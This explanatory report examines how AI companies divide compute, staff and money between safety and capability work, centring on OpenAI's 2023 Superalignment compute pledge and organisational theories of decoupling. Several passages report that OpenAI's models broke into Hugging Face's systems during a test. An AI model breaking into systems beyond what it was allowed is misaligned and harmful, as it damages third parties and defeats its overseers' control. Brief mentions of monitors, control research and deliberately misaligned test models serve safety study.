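# Does Calling Safety a Priority Protect It? Compute, Staff and Budgets for Safety Teams in AI Companies

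## How an AI company divides computing power, staff and money

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell their use. They also employ people to do safety work, which includes research, testing, monitoring and security meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. People disagree about where safety work ends and ordinary product work begins. Most of the other technical staff do capability work, which makes models more capable or products more useful. Both groups draw on the same chips, engineers and budget. The companies often call safety a priority, but how much that means depends on what they do when there aren't enough of these resources for both groups.

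The nominal priority of a kind of work is the rank an organisation says it has. Its effective priority is the rank it has in practice when it competes with other work for something scarce. Suppose a family says that mending the roof comes first. In a month when they can pay for everything, an outsider cannot tell how they rank the roof. Then the car breaks down too, and they can pay only one bill. If they pay for the car, and the next month for a school trip, the roof has an effective priority of third at best, though the family may be sincere in saying it comes first.

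### Compute, and what it does

The resource AI companies most often complain of lacking is computing power, or "compute". They rent or own several kinds of chip, which can be counted together in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a standard data-centre chip) with the same computing power on paper. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates OpenAI's computing power at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. This is roughly a seventeenfold rise in two years.

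Epoch AI based these estimates on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed, which was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. It assumed that OpenAI added chips each year in about the proportions in which Nvidia was selling them, worked out how many of each type the added power could run, and converted the total to a common unit. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025 and the going price of a chip-hour. The two methods nearly agree for 2025, at 1.74 and 1.64 million. For 2024, the cloud bills give 506,000 and the power figures 384,000, so that year's estimate is the least certain of the three.

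Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers it covers, at the end of 2025, look like this:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

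An AI company uses its compute mainly for three things. It runs finished models to answer users' requests, which is called inference. It runs experiments to find out which ideas work. And it carries out final training runs, which produce the models it releases. Experiments and final training runs make up research compute, although companies also count some other jobs as research, such as generating artificial training data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and used the larger share for research in 2024.

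The final training run gets the publicity, but it accounts for a surprisingly small share of research compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training their released models. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending in stock-market filings. The estimates depend on assumptions about chip prices and how busy the chips were, and MiniMax's share falls to around 12 percent without its video models. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than a big run does, so the final run's share of the actual calculations is probably higher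 than its share of the spending. These caveats don't overturn the main finding, which holds across companies of very different sizes.

A safety team competes for chips mostly with other people's experiments. A final training run is one large, visible decision, but experiments are numerous and vary in size, so a manager can gradually trim one team's share without announcing a cut. This is an inference from the proportions in Denain and Wu's breakdown, which has no line for safety.

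### Why money does not quickly become chips

Anthropic's accounts give the best public view of an AI company's total compute spending. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document that United States law requires before a sale of shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and at most an estimated $640 million to free access to its model, Claude. At least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Here too, safety work is counted within a larger item.

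Over the same six months, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue, close to seven dollars for every dollar it spent on serving customers. It says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available compute, so a chip used for research, on safety or anything else, could probably have been earning money. Seven dollars is an average, though, and the next chip moved to serving might earn much less. Anthropic still kept most of its compute out of serving, so immediate revenue doesn't decide every allocation. These totals don't show how safety research fares against other research in the division of compute.

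Even a rich company can run short of chips, because it has to buy much of its computing capacity long before using it. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, yet it was short of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic linked its results to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeds that capacity, it buys compute at short notice, typically at a higher price per unit. Within a given quarter, the supply of chips is therefore close to fixed, and giving more to one team means giving fewer to another. Over a year or two, companies can buy more capacity, and they are increasing their spending quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter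 of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

AI companies have few employees relative to the money involved. Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, and it calculated that each supported more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue. At that ratio, losing a few dozen engineers matters to a product manager about as much as losing a block of chips.

### Who decides, and how often

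OpenAI has said the most about how it divides its resources. Fortune (2024), reporting on the company's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute to one safety team, described a regular compute budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. No such schedule is on record for the other companies.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, gives the main account of how these choices feel from inside. The website Versolexis carries an unofficial transcript of an interview he gave to the *Big Technology Podcast* in the spring of 2026, shortly after OpenAI decided to shut down Sora, its video generator. Brockman described a "stack rank", a list in strict order, with a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its user at the top. He then said that "we are not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things", and added that the pain of deciding how to allocate compute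 increases over time. Even after the seventeenfold rise, more chips had not eased the competition, because each better model brings more customers and more experiments worth trying. He repeated the point in June, in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, where he predicted that the world would not have enough compute to meet all the demand.

Safety does not appear in Brockman's stack rank, but it would be unfair to make much of that, since the interviewer had asked about products and Brockman later said that OpenAI invests a lot in safety and security. OpenAI certainly acted on the ranking, giving up something valuable to free resources for higher priorities. The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* reported that employees had complained about Sora as a drag on computing resources, and that closing it led Disney to abandon a planned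 $1 billion investment.

The same article reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. Some accounts add that safety passed to Mark Chen, the Chief Research Officer. The support for that detail is weaker, as it comes from Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a second-hand account that credits The Information with the news that safety now reports to Chen and security to Brockman. It is plausible, though, because Chen's brief when he took the post was already to push the frontier "in capability and safety", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*.

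If the account is right, one executive is responsible for both safety and the research that competes with it for compute. Intelligibberish objects that this puts safety beneath research, and says an independent overseer would have been better. But reporting to the head of research also keeps a safety team close to the person most likely to have chips to give. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Brockman took over the product organisation as well in April 2026, when the executive Fidji Simo went on leave. He would then have been running both products and security, which is a similarly mixed position.

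Anthropic has published less about its internal choices. It told investors that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that it does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving. It has disclosed who controls the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. After the share sale, the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are chief executive and president. The board can replace the people who allocate chips, but that power does not by itself determine which team gets them in a given quarter.

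Google divides its computing power among its businesses before Google DeepMind gets a share. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work takes slightly under half of Google's total. There is no public account comparable to Brockman's remarks of who sets DeepMind's share or how DeepMind then divides it.

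### What safety teams need

Safety work, treated so far as a single claim on a company's resources, covers at least five kinds of work that run short of different ones. Hard figures are rare, so the needs of each kind are inferred mostly from how people do it.

Alignment research tries to make a model reliably do what its developers and users intend. Researchers train several variants of a model, compare how they behave, and try again. Capability researchers run the same sort of experiment on the same chips, and some alignment experiments are only worth running on the strongest models. Research compute is the most likely bottleneck for this work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said that "so much of the compute" behind Astra, OpenAI's newest model, went into safety and alignment. He gave no number,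 so the share can't be calculated.

Evaluations test what a model can do and is inclined to do, including things its makers don't want it to do. They usually use far fewer chips than training does, but they need specialists who can design a convincing test, such as biologists for a biological risk, and time with the finished model before its release. Having plenty of chips doesn't make up for getting only three days with the model before launch.

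Monitoring watches models while they work, often by having a second model read what the first one wrote or did. Safeguards are barriers around a product, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who may use which abilities. Both run alongside the service, so they use serving compute, and they need more of it as the number of users grows. Safeguards can also reduce sales when they slow down answers or refuse harmless customers. A reserve of research compute would do little for either, and monitoring also needs staff to investigate alarms.

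Security protects models and company systems from intruders and, increasingly, keeps models under test from getting out. It relies mainly on engineers. Brockman said that OpenAI had taken 25 percent of its production engineers, the people who keep its services running, and assigned them to securing the company. They also used Astra to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, which took some compute. The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not done this before its models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Brockman answered that earlier models would have found much less, and that some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a more secure test environment early in the year.

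He gave no starting date for the transfer and did not say how long it would last. His statement is still more informative than the one about compute, because he specified a quarter of a named group of people who would otherwise have been doing something else.

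## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute, 2023 to 2024

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment and promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem the team was meant to solve. Ten months later OpenAI broke up the team, and people who knew the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to a fifth. Much of the dispute since then has been about what OpenAI promised.

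### The announcement

"Superalignment" meant the alignment of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the alignment methods then in use relied on people to judge a model's answers and would stop working once people could no longer judge them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problem and admitted that it might fail. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, would lead the team. Most of the existing alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

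The plan needed a lot of compute. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good at the job as a person, and OpenAI would then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. To build it, the team would train models on tasks too hard for people to grade, using other AI systems to help with the grading. It would also study how far a model's good behaviour carries over to tasks that nobody can check. Then it would search the resulting model automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Last, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Researchers with a plan like this can't make up for a shortage of compute by thinking harder, and they need the most compute late, once the automated researcher exists.

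OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the announcement, in slightly different words. It first said it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

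Many readers understood the pledge more simply. In an opinion piece from the same month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of its compute resources to the team. The South China Morning Post described 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which omits "to date" and could include future chips. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

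### Refused requests for chips

The main account of what happened next is Kahn's (2024) Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which draws on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They all said that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget.

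Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though it was already far below the promised share. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others also took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so his account does not include the executives' reasons.

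Kahn doesn't report how often OpenAI refused other teams' flex requests, which makes its refusals of Superalignment's requests harder to interpret. They are evidence of a shortage if OpenAI was refusing nearly everyone, but evidence that Superalignment ranked low if it was granting similar requests from other researchers.

The team did publish some research, including experiments released in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

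In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI fired Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board after writing that he "deeply regretted" his part. He remained formally employed until May 2024 but never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that he no longer had any role in directing the team, and that he had been the only person on it with enough influence to win arguments about its compute.

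Five of the sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after the fight in November 2023. Another disagreed, saying the team had struggled to get it from the start. If the shortage began only after the fight, the pledge had depended on the chief scientist's standing in the company. But if the team was already short of compute that summer, even a chief scientist with a seat on the board couldn't get the pledge honoured. Both accounts may be partly right, because a problem that got worse must already have existed.

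Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the company shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had been unaware of that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The sources may well have sympathised with the team, and Kahn published no budget documents to support what they said. But they agreed on the central point, and one of the team's leaders had described a shortage under his own name, which makes their account somewhat more credible.

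### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever's resignation is weak evidence about the team's compute. He announced it on May 14, 2024, without complaining about compute. In his farewell post, reprinted in Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial" under its leaders. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, he explained his departure by saying he had "a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He had left to start a competing company, Safe Superintelligence.

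Leike, who resigned the same week, was much more critical. On May 17 he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and was "sometimes" struggling for compute, which made its research harder and harder to do. Leike was very well placed to know, but in the posts Kahn quotes he gave no percentage and did not mention the pledge, and "sometimes" suggests the shortage was intermittent.

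OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on how to make future, more powerful models safe.

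There is a reasonable case for that approach, since researchers can test a model that exists. But OpenAI had set up Superalignment to prepare for systems that didn't exist yet. The change of emphasis may help explain why executives with few chips to spare ranked the team's experiments low, but it doesn't release OpenAI from its promise. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told Bloomberg, in a remark that Fortune quoted, that people like Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and that people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. Hinton was describing two camps from outside the company, so his remark adds little to the evidence about chips.

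### OpenAI's reply

In the summer of 2024, United States senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its 20 percent pledge. OpenAI replied that it continued to uphold the commitment, which it described as dedicating at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than a single team. Altman said the same on X.

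Critics accused OpenAI of rewriting the promise, because people had generally understood it as compute for the Superalignment team. The wording gives OpenAI some support. The longer version of the pledge assigned the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI wrote in the next sentence that it expected many teams to work on it. Chips that another team used for this problem would therefore count.

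A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment in 2023 but a year later described its purpose as "AI safety", which covers far more. OpenAI had distinguished the two in its announcement, where it said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. If the chips that run ChatGPT's safety filters count towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it would have done anyway.

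In its reply to the senators, OpenAI also did not say how much compute it had used so far or when it would supply the rest, and it replaced the four-year limit with "a multi-year period". Four years from the announcement is July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI still has time to keep its promise.

### New evidence in 2026

In spring 2026 the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article runs to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast episode about it (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

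Tech Brew, summarising the investigation, says that Superalignment got around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources had said only that the share was far less than 20 percent. Tech Brew doesn't say who supplied the figure, which total it is a percentage of, or whether OpenAI disputes it. Older chips do less work, so if the figure counts chips, the team's share of the actual computing power was even smaller.

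Some former insiders also testified that spring in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an early funder, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different OpenAI safety team, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. When OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the massive amounts of compute that AI development requires, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

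Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). The same article says the team ended in May 2024, as Kahn did at the time. The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony probably misdates Superalignment's end to late 2024, when OpenAI closed Campbell's own team.

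None of this testimony establishes how much compute the team received, and the trial was poorly suited to settling the question. ABC News reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had warned the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". *Could anything but profit steer AI?* says the jury never reached the merits because it decided that Musk had sued too late. The claim that the team was short of compute therefore still rests mainly on Kahn's unnamed sources, Leike's posts and the New Yorker's reporting.

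### How much compute 20 percent was

The simplest way to work out the size of the pledge is to take a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023, which gives 20,600 H100-equivalents. That amount stays fixed while OpenAI's stock of chips grows:

- 20,600 ÷ 103,000 = 20 percent of the stock at the end of 2023
- 20,600 ÷ 386,000 = 5.3 percent of the stock at the end of 2024
- 20,600 ÷ 1,743,000 = 1.2 percent of the stock at the end of 2025

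OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of compute, though the promise sounded like a commitment to keep the work high among its priorities. That amount became a smaller share of the company's compute each time it bought more chips. By the end of 2025, OpenAI could have supplied every promised chip and still have been using only about one in 85 of its chips for superintelligence alignment.

The quantity was still large, at more than 800 H100-equivalents per person for a team of 25, and an executive could fairly have doubted that the team was ready to use them all. Experiments on models of a fixed size need a certain amount of compute, whatever share of the company's total that is. But alignment researchers often need to study the newest models, and as those grow, the same chips can run fewer experiments.

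The starting figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate is for December, five months after the announcement, and OpenAI probably had fewer chips running in July. However, "secured" could include chips it had contracted for but not yet received. If, for illustration, OpenAI had already contracted by July 2023 for all the chips it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth would be about 77,200 H100-equivalents, nearly four times as many.

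One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The schedule could have been 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. The table below applies these readings to the 103,000 base, using 1 percent for the delayed schedule. The last row shows what a casual reader may have expected, a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI had at the time. All amounts are in H100-equivalents.

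| Reading of the pledge | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Share of 2025 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20,600 | 20,600 | 20,600 | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5,150 | 5,150 | 5,150 | 0.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, 17% in the fourth | 1,030 | 1,030 | 1,030 | 0.06% |
| 20% of the current stock | 20,600 | 77,200 | 348,600 | 20% |

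By the end of 2025, the most generous reading of the pledge gives more than 300 times as much compute as the least generous. Of the three readings that use the 2023 stock of compute, 20 percent each year seems the most natural, because dedicating a fifth of one's chips over four years ordinarily means setting them aside for all four. Under the 5 percent reading, OpenAI would spread a fifth of a single year's computing over four years. The pledge's wording doesn't clearly rule out that reading or the delayed schedule.

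If the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent refers to the 2023 stock, it amounts to roughly 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 to 80 for each member of a team of 25. That is well below 5 percent a year, but it matches the delayed schedule, so it is difficult to prove that OpenAI broke the letter of its promise. A delay could have made sense, since OpenAI planned to use the most compute after it had built an automated researcher. However, there is no report that OpenAI adopted such a schedule, and it disbanded the team before the first year was over.

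### Wording, process and will

The pledge was too vaguely worded to work, whatever anyone intended. OpenAI didn't specify what the 20 percent was a share of, when it would provide the compute or who would receive it. When the team argued for chips at a quarterly budget meeting, it therefore couldn't point to an amount it was owed that quarter. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't tell in May 2024 whether OpenAI was behind.

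The decision process was also weak, if Kahn's sources are right. The pledge covered four years, but OpenAI's leaders allocated compute every quarter and could refuse requests in between. McGrew, who delivered the refusals, ran research, where other projects wanted the same chips. Kahn mentions nobody whose job was to check the budget against the pledge, and nobody the team could appeal to. The team relied on Sutskever's influence, which ended in November 2023. A company can miss its target this way without anyone deciding to abandon it, because each refusal may look sensible when a product launch or another team's experiment seems more urgent.

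It is much harder to judge whether OpenAI's leaders wanted to keep the promise. They may never have meant to provide the compute. They may have meant it in July 2023 and changed their minds as demand grew or after the fight with the board. Or they may have planned all along to provide most of the compute later, and partly to other teams. Any of these would have led to a small allotment and refused requests in the first ten months, so Kahn's evidence doesn't show which is true. In 2026, Altman told the New Yorker that he didn't sympathize with much traditional AI safety work and, according to Tech Brew, that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". These remarks suggest little enthusiasm, but they are poor evidence of what he intended three years earlier.

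OpenAI's internal budgets from the autumn of 2023 would show whether the team was short of compute before Sutskever lost his influence. A list of flex requests from all the research teams would show whether Superalignment fared worse than the others, in which case scarcity alone would not explain the refusals. OpenAI could also have clarified the pledge at any time, without committing more compute, by stating what total the 20 percent was based on, the schedule and the amount used so far. It did not do so when the senators gave it an obvious opportunity, which is the best public evidence that it did not want to be held to a particular number.

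## Why a declared priority can leave resources unchanged

OpenAI's leaders may never have meant to honour the 20 percent pledge, but even a sincerely declared priority can leave budgets unchanged. Long before AI companies existed, researchers who study organisations described several ways this can happen, drawing on cases such as schools, hospitals and manufacturers. One or more of these mechanisms could leave a safety team short of chips.

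### Policy on paper, work in practice

Decoupling is the separation of an organisation's stated policy from its daily practice. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations kept adding formal structure, such as departments, official goals and written procedures. Most theorists assumed that organisations have this structure because it coordinates the work, but field studies kept finding broken rules, decisions nobody carried out and inspections too vague to coordinate anything.

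Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. Law, public opinion and the professions define what a proper organisation looks like. An organisation that fits that definition gains trust and money and is more likely to survive, whether or not the structure helps its work. Safety is one of their examples. As it became a public issue with its own professions and programmes, organisations adopted these too. But the expected structure often reduces efficiency. Enforcing it strictly would harm the work, and measuring how far practice had drifted from it would create a record of the gap. Managers therefore keep the structure and avoid checking closely whether practice follows it.

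This leaves recognisable signs. Managers hand the work to professionals and don't check it. Goals become vague ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), data on results disappear, and inspection becomes a formality. People can't settle disputes using the formal rules, so they settle them informally, which makes it very important to get along with the right colleagues.

The Superalignment team fits this description well. It had a headline percentage but reportedly no clear way to calculate it, and it relied on Sutskever to win arguments about chips. This is weak evidence, though, because a simple change of mind in the autumn of 2023 would have had many of the same effects.

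Decoupling does not imply that anyone lied. Meyer and Rowan thought the good faith that people show in such organisations was "in no way fraudulent". Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a company's responses were local and uncoordinated, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. The series of refused requests for chips at OpenAI could have come about either way.

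Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling of policy from practice where buyers can easily judge the product, because efficiency then decides who succeeds. An AI company's customers can find out in an afternoon whether a new model writes better code, but they can't test whether a piece of alignment research would restrain a model that doesn't exist yet. If the theory is right, practice should depart more easily from promises about that research than from promises about the product.

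### Work that happens but misses its purpose

A company can also do exactly what its policy requires and still not get the result the policy was for. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends. They argue that it has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. As organisations try to monitor activities whose link to the goal is unclear, their structures become more complex, they constantly reform themselves, and they often divert resources from their core goals.

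The problem is worst in what *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* calls highly opaque fields, where practices, causality and performance are hard to understand and chart. AI safety seems to meet all three conditions. OpenAI was doing the kind of work expected under a safety policy when its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI may well have learned something important from the test, but the test also caused some of the harm that testing is meant to prevent.

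This kind of failure is hard to see in a budget. If OpenAI spent its full 20 percent on filters for current products, the budget would show ample spending on safety while the alignment of superintelligence got almost nothing. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, urges researchers to shift from studying whether companies carry out such activities to studying their effects. For an AI company, that would mean asking which decisions its evaluations changed, as well as how many it ran.

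### Goals that wait their turn

Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that a company is a coalition of groups whose different goals are never fully reconciled. It limits conflict partly by attending to those goals one at a time. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, gives the example of a company under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy its customers. The company can first do what the production side wants and later do what the customers want, without ever deciding how to trade one off against the other.

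According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organisations, decision-makers turn to another goal once performance on the current one passes the level they aim for. They respond to poor performance on a lower-priority goal only when the higher-priority goal is going well. AI companies judge their models against those of their rivals, so each strong release elsewhere raises the target for capability. If capability ranks above safety and managers never consider its target met, they will not turn their attention to safety.

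Ranking safety first may not help much either if the safety target is easy to meet. A company whose target is "no serious incident this quarter" will usually meet it. Its managers will have put safety first, but they can quickly turn to capability with a clear conscience.

This theory predicts that attention will return to safety after an incident. *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* (Hu, 2012) quotes a Toyota safety manager who said, after the company's recall, that the demand for safety engineers was forcing it to rebalance resources and might slow product development. OpenAI's transfer of a quarter of its production engineers to security looks similar, if it followed the Hugging Face break-in. The theory also predicts that some of those engineers would return to production once security looked adequate.

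Hu points out that the theory doesn't predict which goal comes next when there are more than two, and AI companies have many. She tested it on fuel efficiency, safety and reliability in cars sold in the United States from 1980 to 2009, and concluded that it needed substantial modification. An airline study by Gaba and Greve, which *Content and process* describes, complicates the theory further. Airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when profits were low, apparently because an accident might then have put them out of business. So if executives see an accident as a greater threat to the company's survival than falling behind, tougher competition need not make safety a lower priority.

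Companies also avoid conflict by keeping spare resources, which researchers call slack. With enough slack, projects with different goals can coexist. AI companies have so few spare chips within any one quarter that they mostly can't avoid conflict this way.

### What reaches the meeting

Managers can't weigh safety against other goals until they notice it. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argued that what a company does depends on what its decision-makers notice and spend time on. Nobody can attend to everything, and which issues people notice depends on the situation they are in. The company creates many of those situations through its meetings, reports, budget forms and job descriptions.

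The same manager may therefore decide differently in different settings without changing their mind about what is important. Ocasio's example is a committee that meets in a factory, where production problems come to mind more readily than at headquarters. The agenda, the length of the meeting and who attends also matter.

Anthropic describes its compute as one resource shared across all its work. If managers divide it in a single meeting, safety researchers compete with teams that have paying customers and a launch date. A manager may sincerely rank safety first and still spend most of that meeting on the launch because it is due on Friday. Seshadri and Shapira's *Managerial Allocation of Time and Effort* calls time one of the more salient constraints on managers, and builds on older models in which managers go from task to task "putting out fires". Safety research seldom seems that urgent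 until something has gone wrong.

An organisation chart is a poor guide to how much attention executives give a team. When Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams, they lost a place on the chief executive's agenda, but he may have spent little time on them before then. Meeting agendas and minutes would be better evidence than the reporting line.

### Success that shows and success that doesn't

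Organisations also learn from results by trial and error. Levitt and March (1988) describe how they become more likely to use routines associated with success in meeting a target, and less likely to use those associated with failure. This works well for capability research, where a new training method raises a test score within days and a better model brings in revenue soon after its release. The benefit of safety work is harder to see, because a prevented accident leaves no visible result and most months pass without an accident even when no safety work is done.

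Several years without an accident are weak evidence that a safety programme works. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a programme halves the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of five accident-free years would be about 90 percent without the programme and 95 percent with it. A manager who initially gave the programme a 50 percent chance of working should raise that to only about 51 percent after five accident-free years. Over the same period, capability teams would have had dozens of measured successes to cite in budget meetings.

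Managers seem to favour clearer signals. *Content and process* covers research which found that they relied more on sales growth than on stock returns because they could judge the company's position more clearly from sales. Short-term goals often took precedence over long-term ones for a similar reason. Economists make a related point about pay: when a job involves several tasks, bonuses shift effort towards whatever is easiest to measure.

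Some safety work does produce visible results. A tester who finds that a model will help with a dangerous request can show the result the same day, and monitoring produces alarms, some of which are real. Work on future systems is at the greatest disadvantage, which may be part of why OpenAI came to prefer testing the models it already had in development.

### A small allocation model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how a sincere declaration can raise safety's share and competition can then wipe out the gain. A manager divides a fixed stock of chips. Capability work gets a share *x* and safety work gets the rest, 1 − *x*. The manager tries to make this total as large as possible:

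a·log(x) + w·b·log(1−x)

*a* is how much capability matters to the manager, and *b* is how much safety matters before any declaration. The weight *w* starts at 1, and a declaration can raise it. Because of the logarithms, each extra chip given to one kind of work adds less than the chip before.

The manager should move chips until the last one would be worth the same in either place, which happens when a/x = wb/(1−x). Safety's share is then wb/(a + wb). The table sets *b* at 1 throughout.

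| Situation | a | w | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the declaration | 9 | 1 | 1/10 = 10% |
| The declaration doubles safety's weight | 9 | 2 | 2/11 = 18% |
| Competition then triples the value of capability | 27 | 2 | 2/29 = 7% |
| The same competition, with no declaration | 27 | 1 | 1/28 = 4% |

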